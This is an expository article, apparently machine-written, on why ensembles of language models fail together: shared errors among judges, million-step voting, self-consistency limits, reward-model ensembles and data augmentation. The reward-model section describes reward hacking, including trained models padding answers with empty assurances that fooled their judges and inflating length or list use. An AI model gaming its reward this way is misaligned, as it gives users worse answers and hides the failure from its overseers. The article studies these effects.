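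All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, so $\beta$ was 5.1% and a perfect selector would have been right on 94.9%. The panel did much worse because five or more judges often shared an error that the others avoided. Some of the errors are debatable, since Kohli deliberately included many questions on which the 100 people disagreed, and the most common label may not be the only reasonable one. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

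Chen measured the co-failure rate directly, with 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, every model failed on the same 17, which makes $\beta$ 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model was right on 83.6% of the problems, so no vote or router could have beaten it by more than 11.2 points. Chen also estimated $\beta$ from the pairwise correlations alone, by fitting a standard statistical model to them, and got 2.1%, less than half the measured rate. Some of the 17 failures may be mistakes in the answer key, like many of the errors that Guo's image classifiers shared. In a separate programming test, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems whose published solution passed the grader. All 18 models tested failed on five of those 63 problems (7.9%).

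How often all the models failed together depended heavily on the format of the questions. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. Chen then removed the answer options and put the questions to 18 models, with a panel of language models grading the replies. All 18 were wrong on ten (12.7%) of the 79 questions for which every model had a graded answer. Luck explains part of the difference. If 18 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them missed a question would be less than 1%. A co-failure rate near zero on a multiple-choice test may therefore reflect only lucky guesses.

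Having a right answer among the models' outputs helps little unless the system can tell which one it is. On a mixture of easier questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a selector that always picked a correct model when there was one would have scored 96.7%. Chen trained several routers to choose a model from the wording of the question, and none achieved a reliable gain over always using the best model. GPT-5-mini, used as a router and given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same top model. Majority voting did worse. Across all 455 possible groups of three models, the vote was on average 2 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on this mixture, and 10 points less accurate on a harder set.

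*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 15 models that answered 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is partly because the weakest models, which scored under 60%, had votes that counted as much as those of the strongest. But the average model scored about 75%, and the majority vote of 15 independent models with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

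In both of these comparisons, and in Kohli's, identifying the best single model required knowing the answers. A developer without labelled questions can't be sure which model is best. On Colombian law, the vote still did about 10 points better than the average model.

### Where shared errors come from

Shared training data is the most obvious possible cause, since all large language models learn from much of the same public internet. The effect is well established within one ensemble. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, averaging could not remove the error that came from training every member on the same text. The evidence is indirect for models from different companies, because outsiders can't compare their training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about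 future events. It suggests overlapping data, similar architectures and similar training on human feedback as possible causes, but tests none of them. The correlations also overstate the faults the models share, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Even forecasters who all gave the correct probability for each event would have perfectly correlated errors.

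There is better evidence that related models share errors. In the regression by Kim, Garg and colleagues, two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed on more of their joint errors if they came from the same company (by 6.6 percentage points) or had the same architecture (by 7.6 points). On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. The regression can't show that architecture itself is responsible, because models with the same architecture often share training data or weights as well. Two Meta models agreed on 97% of their joint errors, probably because one, which also handles images, was based on the other, a text-only model. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of theirs, though they have no publicly stated connection.

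Choosing members from different families therefore helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini at the top (0.60). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The reason is that joint errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and error correlation $\rho$, then

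$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while leaving $\rho$ at 0.36 reduces joint errors to 6.8%. Replacing one model with a more diverse but less accurate one can therefore increase joint errors.

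Models can also fail together without sharing any training data or design, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each wrong on 2% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones, one question in ten is hard, and their errors on any given question are independent. Each model is wrong 10% of the time overall. Both are wrong on 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%, of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent across all questions. Eckhardt and Lee argued in 1985 that separately written programs cannot be assumed to fail independently. Knight and Leveson offered uneven difficulty as one explanation for their own result, and the students largely agreed about which parts of the problem were hardest.

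A difficult question can also lead people or models to make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson thought that none of their shared faults came from an unclear specification. Ron and colleagues gave AI agents the same specification and traced many of the joint failures to parts that were especially hard or ambiguous. In the Colombian study, all 15 models failed on five questions. The right answer to one was "both" and to another "none of the above", and models tend to prefer a concrete option. A third question depended on a document that the models had not received, a fourth was ambiguous, and the fifth concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. At least some of these failures were therefore due to flaws in the questions. Kohli's judges showed a clearer shared bias. When all nine were wrong, "contradiction" made up 51% of the wrong answers, although it was the right answer to only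 16.5% of the questions.

How difficult people find the questions explains little of the correlation in Kohli's panel. Disagreement among the 100 annotators accounted for 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel and independent voters on the main dataset, and at most about a third on the others. The models may still have difficulty with the same questions for reasons that human disagreement doesn't measure.

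Most worryingly, models may become more alike as they improve. On Helm, when two models were both one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on joint errors was about 13.5 points higher, a much larger effect than being made by the same company. On the Hugging Face questions, it was 5 points higher. Kim, Garg and colleagues conclude that models that look different may be converging in their outputs. But agreement could also be higher because the errors that better models still make are increasingly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the true answer and be marked as making the same mistake. The regression doesn't separate these explanations. The Colombian study also reports that models group by ability rather than by company, but it measured agreement on all answers, and two accurate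 models often agree because they are both right.

### Choosing members that fail differently

Even so, different models usually fail together less often than repeated runs of one model. Chen compared three answers from the best single model with one answer from each of three different models, drawn from a group of six with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. The error correlation was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models. The mixed ensemble was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, its advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. The advantage depends on the models being similarly accurate. When their accuracies differed widely, the weaker models could outvote the best one, which is why most of Chen's groups of three did worse than their strongest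 member.

Programs written by language models also tend to fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, voting gave less than 30% of that improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. Even programs that failed on different tests often contained the same underlying mistake.

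A developer could select members by comparing their errors on labelled questions, but that requires labels for the task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to avoid the need for labels. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and measured how much more a compression program shortened two models' responses when it processed them together instead of separately. Responses that share patterns compress better together. To remove the effects of response length and the characters each model uses, they repeated the measurement on responses with the characters shuffled and kept only the differences that shuffling could not explain.

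Models that were further apart on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks that Tieman and Markou tried. They then picked the 200 most diverse groups of five models and compared their majority votes with those of equally capable groups. Per 100 questions, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right ones, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for the other groups. Requiring four of the five models to agree left more questions unanswered, and the diverse groups were then no less likely to be wrong than the other groups at the same rate of answering. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning removed fewer wrong answers than choosing by compression. Tieman and Markou think the gains are modest partly because the available models differ so little. They suspect this is because the models have similar data, architectures and training methods, and because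 some are trained on the outputs of others.

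## Voting on long tasks and ensembles of reward models

A model that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and almost no chance of completing a million. Voting on every step can bring that chance close to 100%, even when all the votes come from one model. Ensembles give much weaker protection when developers use the ensemble's scores to train another model, because training steers that model towards outputs that every member of the ensemble overrates.

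### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step voting to the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Researchers at Apple had reported earlier in 2025 that leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but that their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

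Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER, which makes a fresh call to a language model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a procedure to follow. The procedure is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which together count as one vote. MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format. It repeats the call until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

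The lead required depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$ and that all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. If the right answer wins after $w$ wrong votes, it has received $w+k$ right ones, and any particular order of those votes has probability $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one, produces a race that the rival wins, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first probability is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times the second. Every race that the right answer wins has a mirror image of this kind, so its total chance of winning is also $(p/(1-p))^k$ times the rival's. The race is certain to end eventually, so the two chances add up to one, and therefore

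$$P(\text{right answer wins})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

A task of $s$ steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power $s$. With $p=0.99$ and $k=3$, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, so a task of a million steps has a 36% chance of success. With $k=4$, it goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of success is 99%. A lead of four takes only about 4.1 votes per step on average. Each further vote of lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger for the same chance of success.

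Voting works this well only because MAKER votes on single moves. At the same accuracy per move, a model that wrote out 1,000 moves at once would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and its attempts would almost never match closely enough to count as votes for the same answer. Meyerson and colleagues show that the computation needed to reach a given reliability rises exponentially with the number of moves per vote.

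Before the full run, they measured each model's error rate on single moves and projected what it would cost to give the whole task at least a 95% chance of success. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning, was wrong on 0.22% of moves. It needed a lead of three votes, at a projected cost of about $3,500. The reasoning model o3-mini was slightly more accurate but would have cost about $9,400. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 18% of moves, so it would have needed a lead of 12 and about $71,000. The open model gpt-oss-20b was cheapest, at $1,700, but the service hosting it was less dependable. Llama 3.2 3B got the moves wrong every time, so voting could not have helped it.

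They chose GPT-4.1-mini, which completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. By the formula, its chance of doing so was about 99%, but it would have been 0.6% with a lead of two.

### What step-by-step voting requires

The steps must be known in advance. Every prompt in the experiment contained a correct procedure, and Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the announcement from Cognizant, where most of them work, describes the result as carrying out a known plan and leaves planning to later research. They did try having models also propose and vote on ways to divide a problem. This version multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy, but these problems are small compared with a million-step task.

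The right answer must also be the most common one at every step. If it gets 60% of the votes at some step and a single rival gets the rest, a lead of three produces the right answer only 77% of the time. One such step among a million would limit the whole task's chance of success to 77%. A larger lead would fix that step, but it would make the right answer less likely to win at a step where it gets only 40% of the votes and a single rival gets 60%. A lead of three would produce the right answer there 23% of the time, and a lead of ten only 1.7%.

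Finally, the formula assumes that repeated samples err independently, with the same error rate at every step. GPT-4.1-mini's errors came close to this. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times, but this is weak evidence because independent errors would have produced only about 0.05 double failures. The million-step run was a better test. With long and badly formatted replies included, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than expected from independent errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the suspect replies removed some of the double failures, and Meyerson and colleagues think discarding them may be essential on long tasks.

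One step took 18 votes to settle. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some replies the model read one list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The right answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples. Nobody knows why this position was so difficult for the model. A task with less uniform steps could easily include one where the wrong answer wins.

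Many tasks do not divide into a simple chain. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) analyse tasks made of many linked claims, such as the steps of a proof, where a check on several claims can settle one that no agent could resolve alone. They prove under what conditions a network of agents and checks will resolve almost every claim. But their theory assumes that an agent either answers correctly or gives no usable answer, and it leaves out confident mistakes and correlated failures, which voting handles worst.

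### Voting on one model's final answers

More often, developers apply voting to final answers. In self-consistency, a method from 2022, a model generates many answers to the same question with some randomness, and the system returns the most frequent one. Like averaging the runs of o4-mini, this removes the variation between runs but not a bias towards a particular wrong answer.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly the vote settles. Suppose a question has $A$ possible answers, and let $\gamma$ be the difference between the probabilities of the model's most common answer and its second most common. With $K$ independent samples, the vote returns the most common answer with probability at least

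$$1-(A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}.$$

If a model choosing among four options gives one answer 50% of the time and the next most likely answer 30% of the time, a vote over 300 samples will pick the 50% answer at least 99.3% of the time, whether or not it is right. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as samples accumulate, the chance of a correct vote approaches one if the right answer is the model's most likely answer, and zero if some wrong answer is more likely.

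The effect of voting on a model's overall accuracy therefore depends on how its errors are spread over the questions. Suppose a model answering yes-or-no questions is right 95% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but only 30% of the time on the tenth. A single answer is right 88.5% of the time. With unlimited voting, the model is always right on the easier questions, which adds 4.5 percentage points, and always wrong on the harder ones, which subtracts 3. Its overall accuracy is then 90%, and further samples can't raise it. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, when there are two possible answers, adding voters brings the majority's error rate closer and closer to the probability that whatever the voters have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

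There is also a limit on how much voting can raise or lower accuracy. For answers that are simply right or wrong, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that the change can't exceed the average of $\min(p_i, 1-p_i)$ across questions, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly. A model that gives the same answer to a question every time therefore gains nothing from voting, however many samples it produces.

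Voting can raise a small model's average accuracy even when it lowers the chance of a right answer on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond from both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. These percentages count every loss, however small, and a few large gains outweighed the losses. The largest loss on a single question was 47 percentage points, and the largest gain was about 70.

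Bahuguna found no reliable way to tell in advance which questions to vote on. Even on the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. For Qwen, Bahuguna also measured how strongly the model favoured its chosen option over the next best. Among answers to the same question, this margin was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. These are weak models on hard questions, and the most common answer from stronger models will more often be right.

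The same limit applies to better models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models to each of 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing among them could have corrected fewer than half of the errors.

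Ma and Zhang then obtained eight more responses and replaced the original answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the answer. When the original answer was wrong, the new responses usually failed to agree on any answer. Asking the model to write programs and running them worked better. Requiring at least six of the eight programs to agree corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and spoiled no right ones, although the changes affected only a few questions. Requiring at least five corrected 2.8 and spoiled 0.7. Taking the extra responses from a different model never clearly beat using the more accurate of the two models alone.

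### Training against reward models

In all of these cases, the question or puzzle is fixed before the models answer it. When another model trains on an ensemble's scores, however, the outputs the ensemble judges depend on its own errors.

Developers use reward models to teach a language model what people want. People compare pairs of responses to the same request, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Under the usual formula, if two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, a person will prefer the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. A difference of one point corresponds to 73%. The scores can then guide the language model in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, it writes $n$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself to maximise

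$$E[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the probabilities of responses have moved from their starting values, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving them.

This problem has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use to analyse the effect of errors in the scores:

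$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. An error in the score appears in the exponent, so overrating a response by $\delta$ multiplies its weight by $e^{\delta/\lambda}$. If $\lambda=0.1$ and $\delta=1$, the factor is about 22,000. Suppose a bad response starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and deserves the same score as all the others, but the reward model overrates it by one point. After ideal training on the mistaken score, the model gives that response 18% of the time. A reward model can look accurate on ordinary responses and still have this effect, because the response it misjudges was too rare to show up in testing. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gains reward by exploiting such errors instead of improving.

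An ensemble helps if its members misjudge different responses. If only one of five reward models overrates the bad response by a point, their average overrates it by 0.2. This multiplies the response's weight by 7.4, but its probability stays below 1 in 10,000. If all five overrate it by a point, so does their average, and the probability again reaches 18%. Training therefore mainly amplifies the errors that the models share.

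Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google described this pattern in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which mainly examined how much the members of a reward ensemble need to differ. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the selection of training text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. The reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons from the same source as their training data, but they disagreed much more about the best responses a language model could offer. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

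Ensembles of five did better than single reward models, especially when the members differed in pretraining. In a test on summaries of online posts, a language model wrote several summaries and the reward models picked one. A larger reward model, acting as judge, compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one from the same language model. It preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when the ensemble's members had different pretraining. The judge had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. A language model with no access to those comparisons also preferred the ensembles' results, but it detected more reward hacking.

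The ensembles did not prevent several obvious hacks. In one task, about 8% of the responses that people had compared were lists, but after training on the ensemble's scores, roughly half of the assistant's responses were. In another task, summaries grew to twice their original length. In a third, where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Training on each member separately produced similar changes. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty when members disagreed, but it had little effect overall. Such a penalty can't lower a score that all the members agree on. The researchers suggest that training pushes responses far from any that people had compared, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

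In December 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a result that explains this. They assume that the reward models come independently from one source, such as repeated training runs, and write $\bar r$ for the average score over infinitely many runs. As the ensemble grows, the true quality of the language model trained on it converges to that of a model trained on $\bar r$. The errors vanish in the limit if $\bar r$ equals the true reward, but any bias the runs share remains in $\bar r$ and in the final model's behaviour. The expected distance from the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for an ensemble of $n$ members, so halving it takes four times as many members.

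Even without a shared bias, this guarantee can be weak for an ensemble of practical size. In the worst case, it contains a constant that may be as large as $e^{2M/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $M$ is the largest possible size of a score. For $M=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this is almost 5 billion. Real ensembles may converge much faster than the worst case allows, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test any.

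Rentschler and Roberts (January 2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. A language model, rather than a purpose-built reward model, read each solution and judged whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first this worked well, even when the model judged its own solutions. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the true answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer must be correct, or repeated the answer many times.

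Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the scores of four judges: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral Nemo. This made the reward smoother, but late in training it again kept rising while true accuracy fell, because the model had found patterns of empty argument that most of the judges accepted. The judges came from four different developers, so the weakness was not limited to one company's training. However, all four were small, and one was the model being trained, so it changed during training. Stronger judges might have taken longer to fool.

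Giving the judge a few true answers helped more than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training. With true answers for only 1% of the problems, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse.

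## How data augmentation works

An ensemble combines trained models, so it keeps any faults they all learned from their training data. Data augmentation changes the data instead. A developer can shift a photograph of a cat by a few pixels, mirror it or darken it, and a classifier should still label each copy "cat". The model then learns from inputs around each example as well as from the example itself.

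Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the $n$ examples in the sample:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is the loss. Augmentation replaces each example with a distribution $\nu$ of altered copies $\tilde x$ and their labels $\tilde y$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\sim\nu(\cdot\mid x_i,y_i)}\Big[\ell\big(f(\tilde x),\tilde y\big)\Big].$$

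In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) credit this objective to Chapelle and others, who called it vicinal risk minimization in 2000. Each time an example comes up in training, the program draws a new altered copy of it. Over many passes, the average loss on these copies approximates the expectation, so nobody has to compute it directly.

In most methods $\tilde y$ is the original label. This is correct only if the alteration is label-preserving, meaning that it doesn't change the right answer. Mirroring a photo of a cat preserves its label, but mirroring a "b" turns it into a "d", and turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. Choosing suitable alterations therefore takes knowledge of the data, and a bad choice trains the model on wrong labels.

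The altered copies should also resemble inputs the model will receive. According to *Multi-Sample ζ-mixup* (2022), theory predicts good results on new data if the neighbourhoods approximate the real data distribution well, or if training chooses from a small enough class of models. Modern networks belong to very large classes, so their results on new data depend heavily on the choice of alterations.

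### Noise as a penalty on the weights

The simplest alteration is to add random noise to each input. Take a linear model, which predicts $w\cdot x=\sum_j w_jx_j$, and let the noise $\varepsilon$ have independent components with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error on a noisy copy of $x$ is

$$E\big[(y-w\cdot x-w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big]=(y-w\cdot x)^2-2(y-w\cdot x)\,E[w\cdot\varepsilon]+E\big[(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big].$$

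The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero. In the last term, the products of different noise components also average to zero, which leaves $\sum_j w_j^2\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$E\big[(y-w\cdot x-w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big]=(y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2 .$$

Training on noisy inputs is thus equivalent to training on clean ones with a penalty of $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the weights. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) note in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that this equivalence is exact for linear regression. The penalty has the same form as the weight decay in some of the earlier language-model experiments.

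The penalty discourages the model from relying heavily on any one input. Suppose ten neighbouring pixels always have the same value. A weight of 10 on one of them gives the same prediction as a weight of 1 on each, but the squared length is 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. The penalty is smaller when the weight is spread out because independent noise in ten pixels partly cancels out. Shrinking the weights also makes them vary less from one training sample to another, which reduces variance, but it adds some bias. If the true relation is $y=2x$ and $x^2$ averages 1, noise with $\sigma^2=0.25$ moves the best weight from 2 to 1.6.

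*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extended the result to any network trained on squared error, provided the noise is small. Adding noise $\varepsilon$ to an input $x$ changes the network's output by roughly $\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)$, where the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the output changes with each input. The gradient therefore replaces the weights in the penalty, which becomes $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, averaged over the data. The expansion also produces a term that depends on the curvature of $f$, but Bishop showed that it is negligible at the minimum. Training with noise therefore favours outputs that change slowly near the examples, which is also the aim of a continuity constraint.

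Adding random noise is a crude way to generate examples similar to the original. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and a random change almost always leads out of it. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) tried noise that moves an example along the surface on which the data lie. This noise gave better predictions for new points than ordinary noise did on strongly curved test surfaces in three dimensions.

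### Averaging over transformations

Mirroring a photograph adds no bias as long as mirrored pictures are as common in the data distribution as the originals. Chen, Dobriban and Lee prove this in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) for any set of transformations that leaves the distribution of examples and their labels unchanged.

Let $f(X)$ be a quantity that depends on a random example $X$, such as the model's loss on it. Let $g$ be a transformation drawn at random from the set, and let $\bar f(x)=E_g[f(gx)]$ be the average over all the transformed versions of $x$. Since $gX$ has the same distribution as $X$,

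$$E\big[\bar f(X)\big]=E_g\,E_X\big[f(gX)\big]=E\big[f(X)\big],$$

so averaging adds no bias. The variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(X)=\mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X)+E_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_g\,f(gX)\big].$$

The last term is the variation among versions of the same example, and averaging over those versions removes it. Suppose a model's loss is 0.2 on a photograph and 0.6 on its mirror image. An ordinary sample contains one or the other by chance, which adds a variance of 0.04. Averaging the two losses gives 0.4 whichever version was sampled, so it removes that variance but not the variance between different photographs.

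The same argument applies to whole models. If a developer trained a separate model on each transformed version of the sample and averaged their predictions, the bias would stay the same and the variance could only fall. In practice, developers average the loss during training instead, which takes much less computation but is a different operation. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging the loss has a similar benefit when the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, but a deep network's loss does not.

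Requiring a transformation to leave the data distribution unchanged is stricter than requiring it to preserve labels. An upside-down cat is still a cat, but few photographs are taken upside down, so flipping images this way changes the distribution. When the change is slight, averaging over transformed copies still lowers variance but can add some bias.

### Crops, flips and corruptions

The standard method for photographs is to crop each picture at random and mirror it half of the time. Chen and colleagues tested this with a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, repeating the experiment 15 times. Augmentation made the network more accurate on new pictures, and the benefit was larger when they halved the training set. This fits the theory, because a smaller sample leaves more variance for augmentation to remove.

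Developers also simulate damage to the input. They cover a random square of the picture with grey, replace a patch with random pixels, or add artificial texture to medical scans. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which such changes lowered the error on new data and made networks more robust to corrupted inputs. Their theorem does not explain these gains, because a photograph with a grey square over it is less common than one without, so the explanation must come from the effect of noise.

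One corruption for which the mathematics is simple is to delete each input feature with probability $\delta$ and multiply the remaining ones by $1/(1-\delta)$, so that the average stays the same. For a linear model and squared error, the penalty on an example becomes

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j x_j^2w_j^2 .$$

A feature that is zero in an example adds nothing to the penalty for that example. A rare but informative feature, such as an unusual word in a document, can therefore keep a large weight, whereas ordinary noise would penalise it on every example. Wager and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation, using a classifier with a similar penalty. They gave it 75 training examples with 1,050 features. Only 50 of the features were useful, and each of these appeared in 4% of examples. On new examples that contained useful features, training with deletions gave 73% accuracy, compared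 with 66% for the usual penalty on squared weights. Over all new examples, the figures were 55% and 53%. These results show that the mechanism works, but the simulation was designed to suit it.

### Mixing two examples

The method called mixup gives up label preservation and changes the label along with the input. It draws two training examples at random, together with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and trains on

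$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j .$$

If $\lambda=0.7$ and the pictures show a cat and a dog, the network receives the two superimposed and learns to output "70% cat, 30% dog". Training on such pictures is meant to make the output change steadily between examples instead of jumping at some arbitrary point, even though the network isn't expected to encounter them in use. A setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly the pictures mix. When $\alpha$ is small, most values of $\lambda$ are close to 0 or 1, so one picture dominates.

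Zhang and colleagues added mixup to the usual crops and flips on ImageNet. After 90 passes through the data, mixup reduced the error of a ResNet-50 network only from 23.5% to 23.3%. After 200 passes, it reduced the error from 23.6% to 22.1%, because only the network trained with mixup had kept improving. For a smaller network, mixup reduced error from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On recordings of spoken commands, it reduced a large network's error from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised a small network's from 10.3% to 11.3%. The small network may have lacked the capacity to fit the mixtures as well as the originals.

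The most striking gain came when training labels were wrong. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. A network trained without mixing reproduced more than 99% of the corrupted labels and misclassified 44.6% of test pictures. With strong mixing, the network reproduced only about 14% of the corrupted labels and misclassified 12.7% of test pictures. Random labels are hard to memorise when a picture never appears twice in the same mixture.

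### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Adding random noise to the training data prepares a model poorly for such changes. In a linear model, the most damaging change of length $r$ lies along the weight vector $w$ and moves the output by $r\|w\|$. A random change of the same length typically moves it by only $r\|w\|/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the worst change has about 55 times the effect of a typical random one.

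Adversarial training therefore replaces the average over the neighbourhood with its worst point:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

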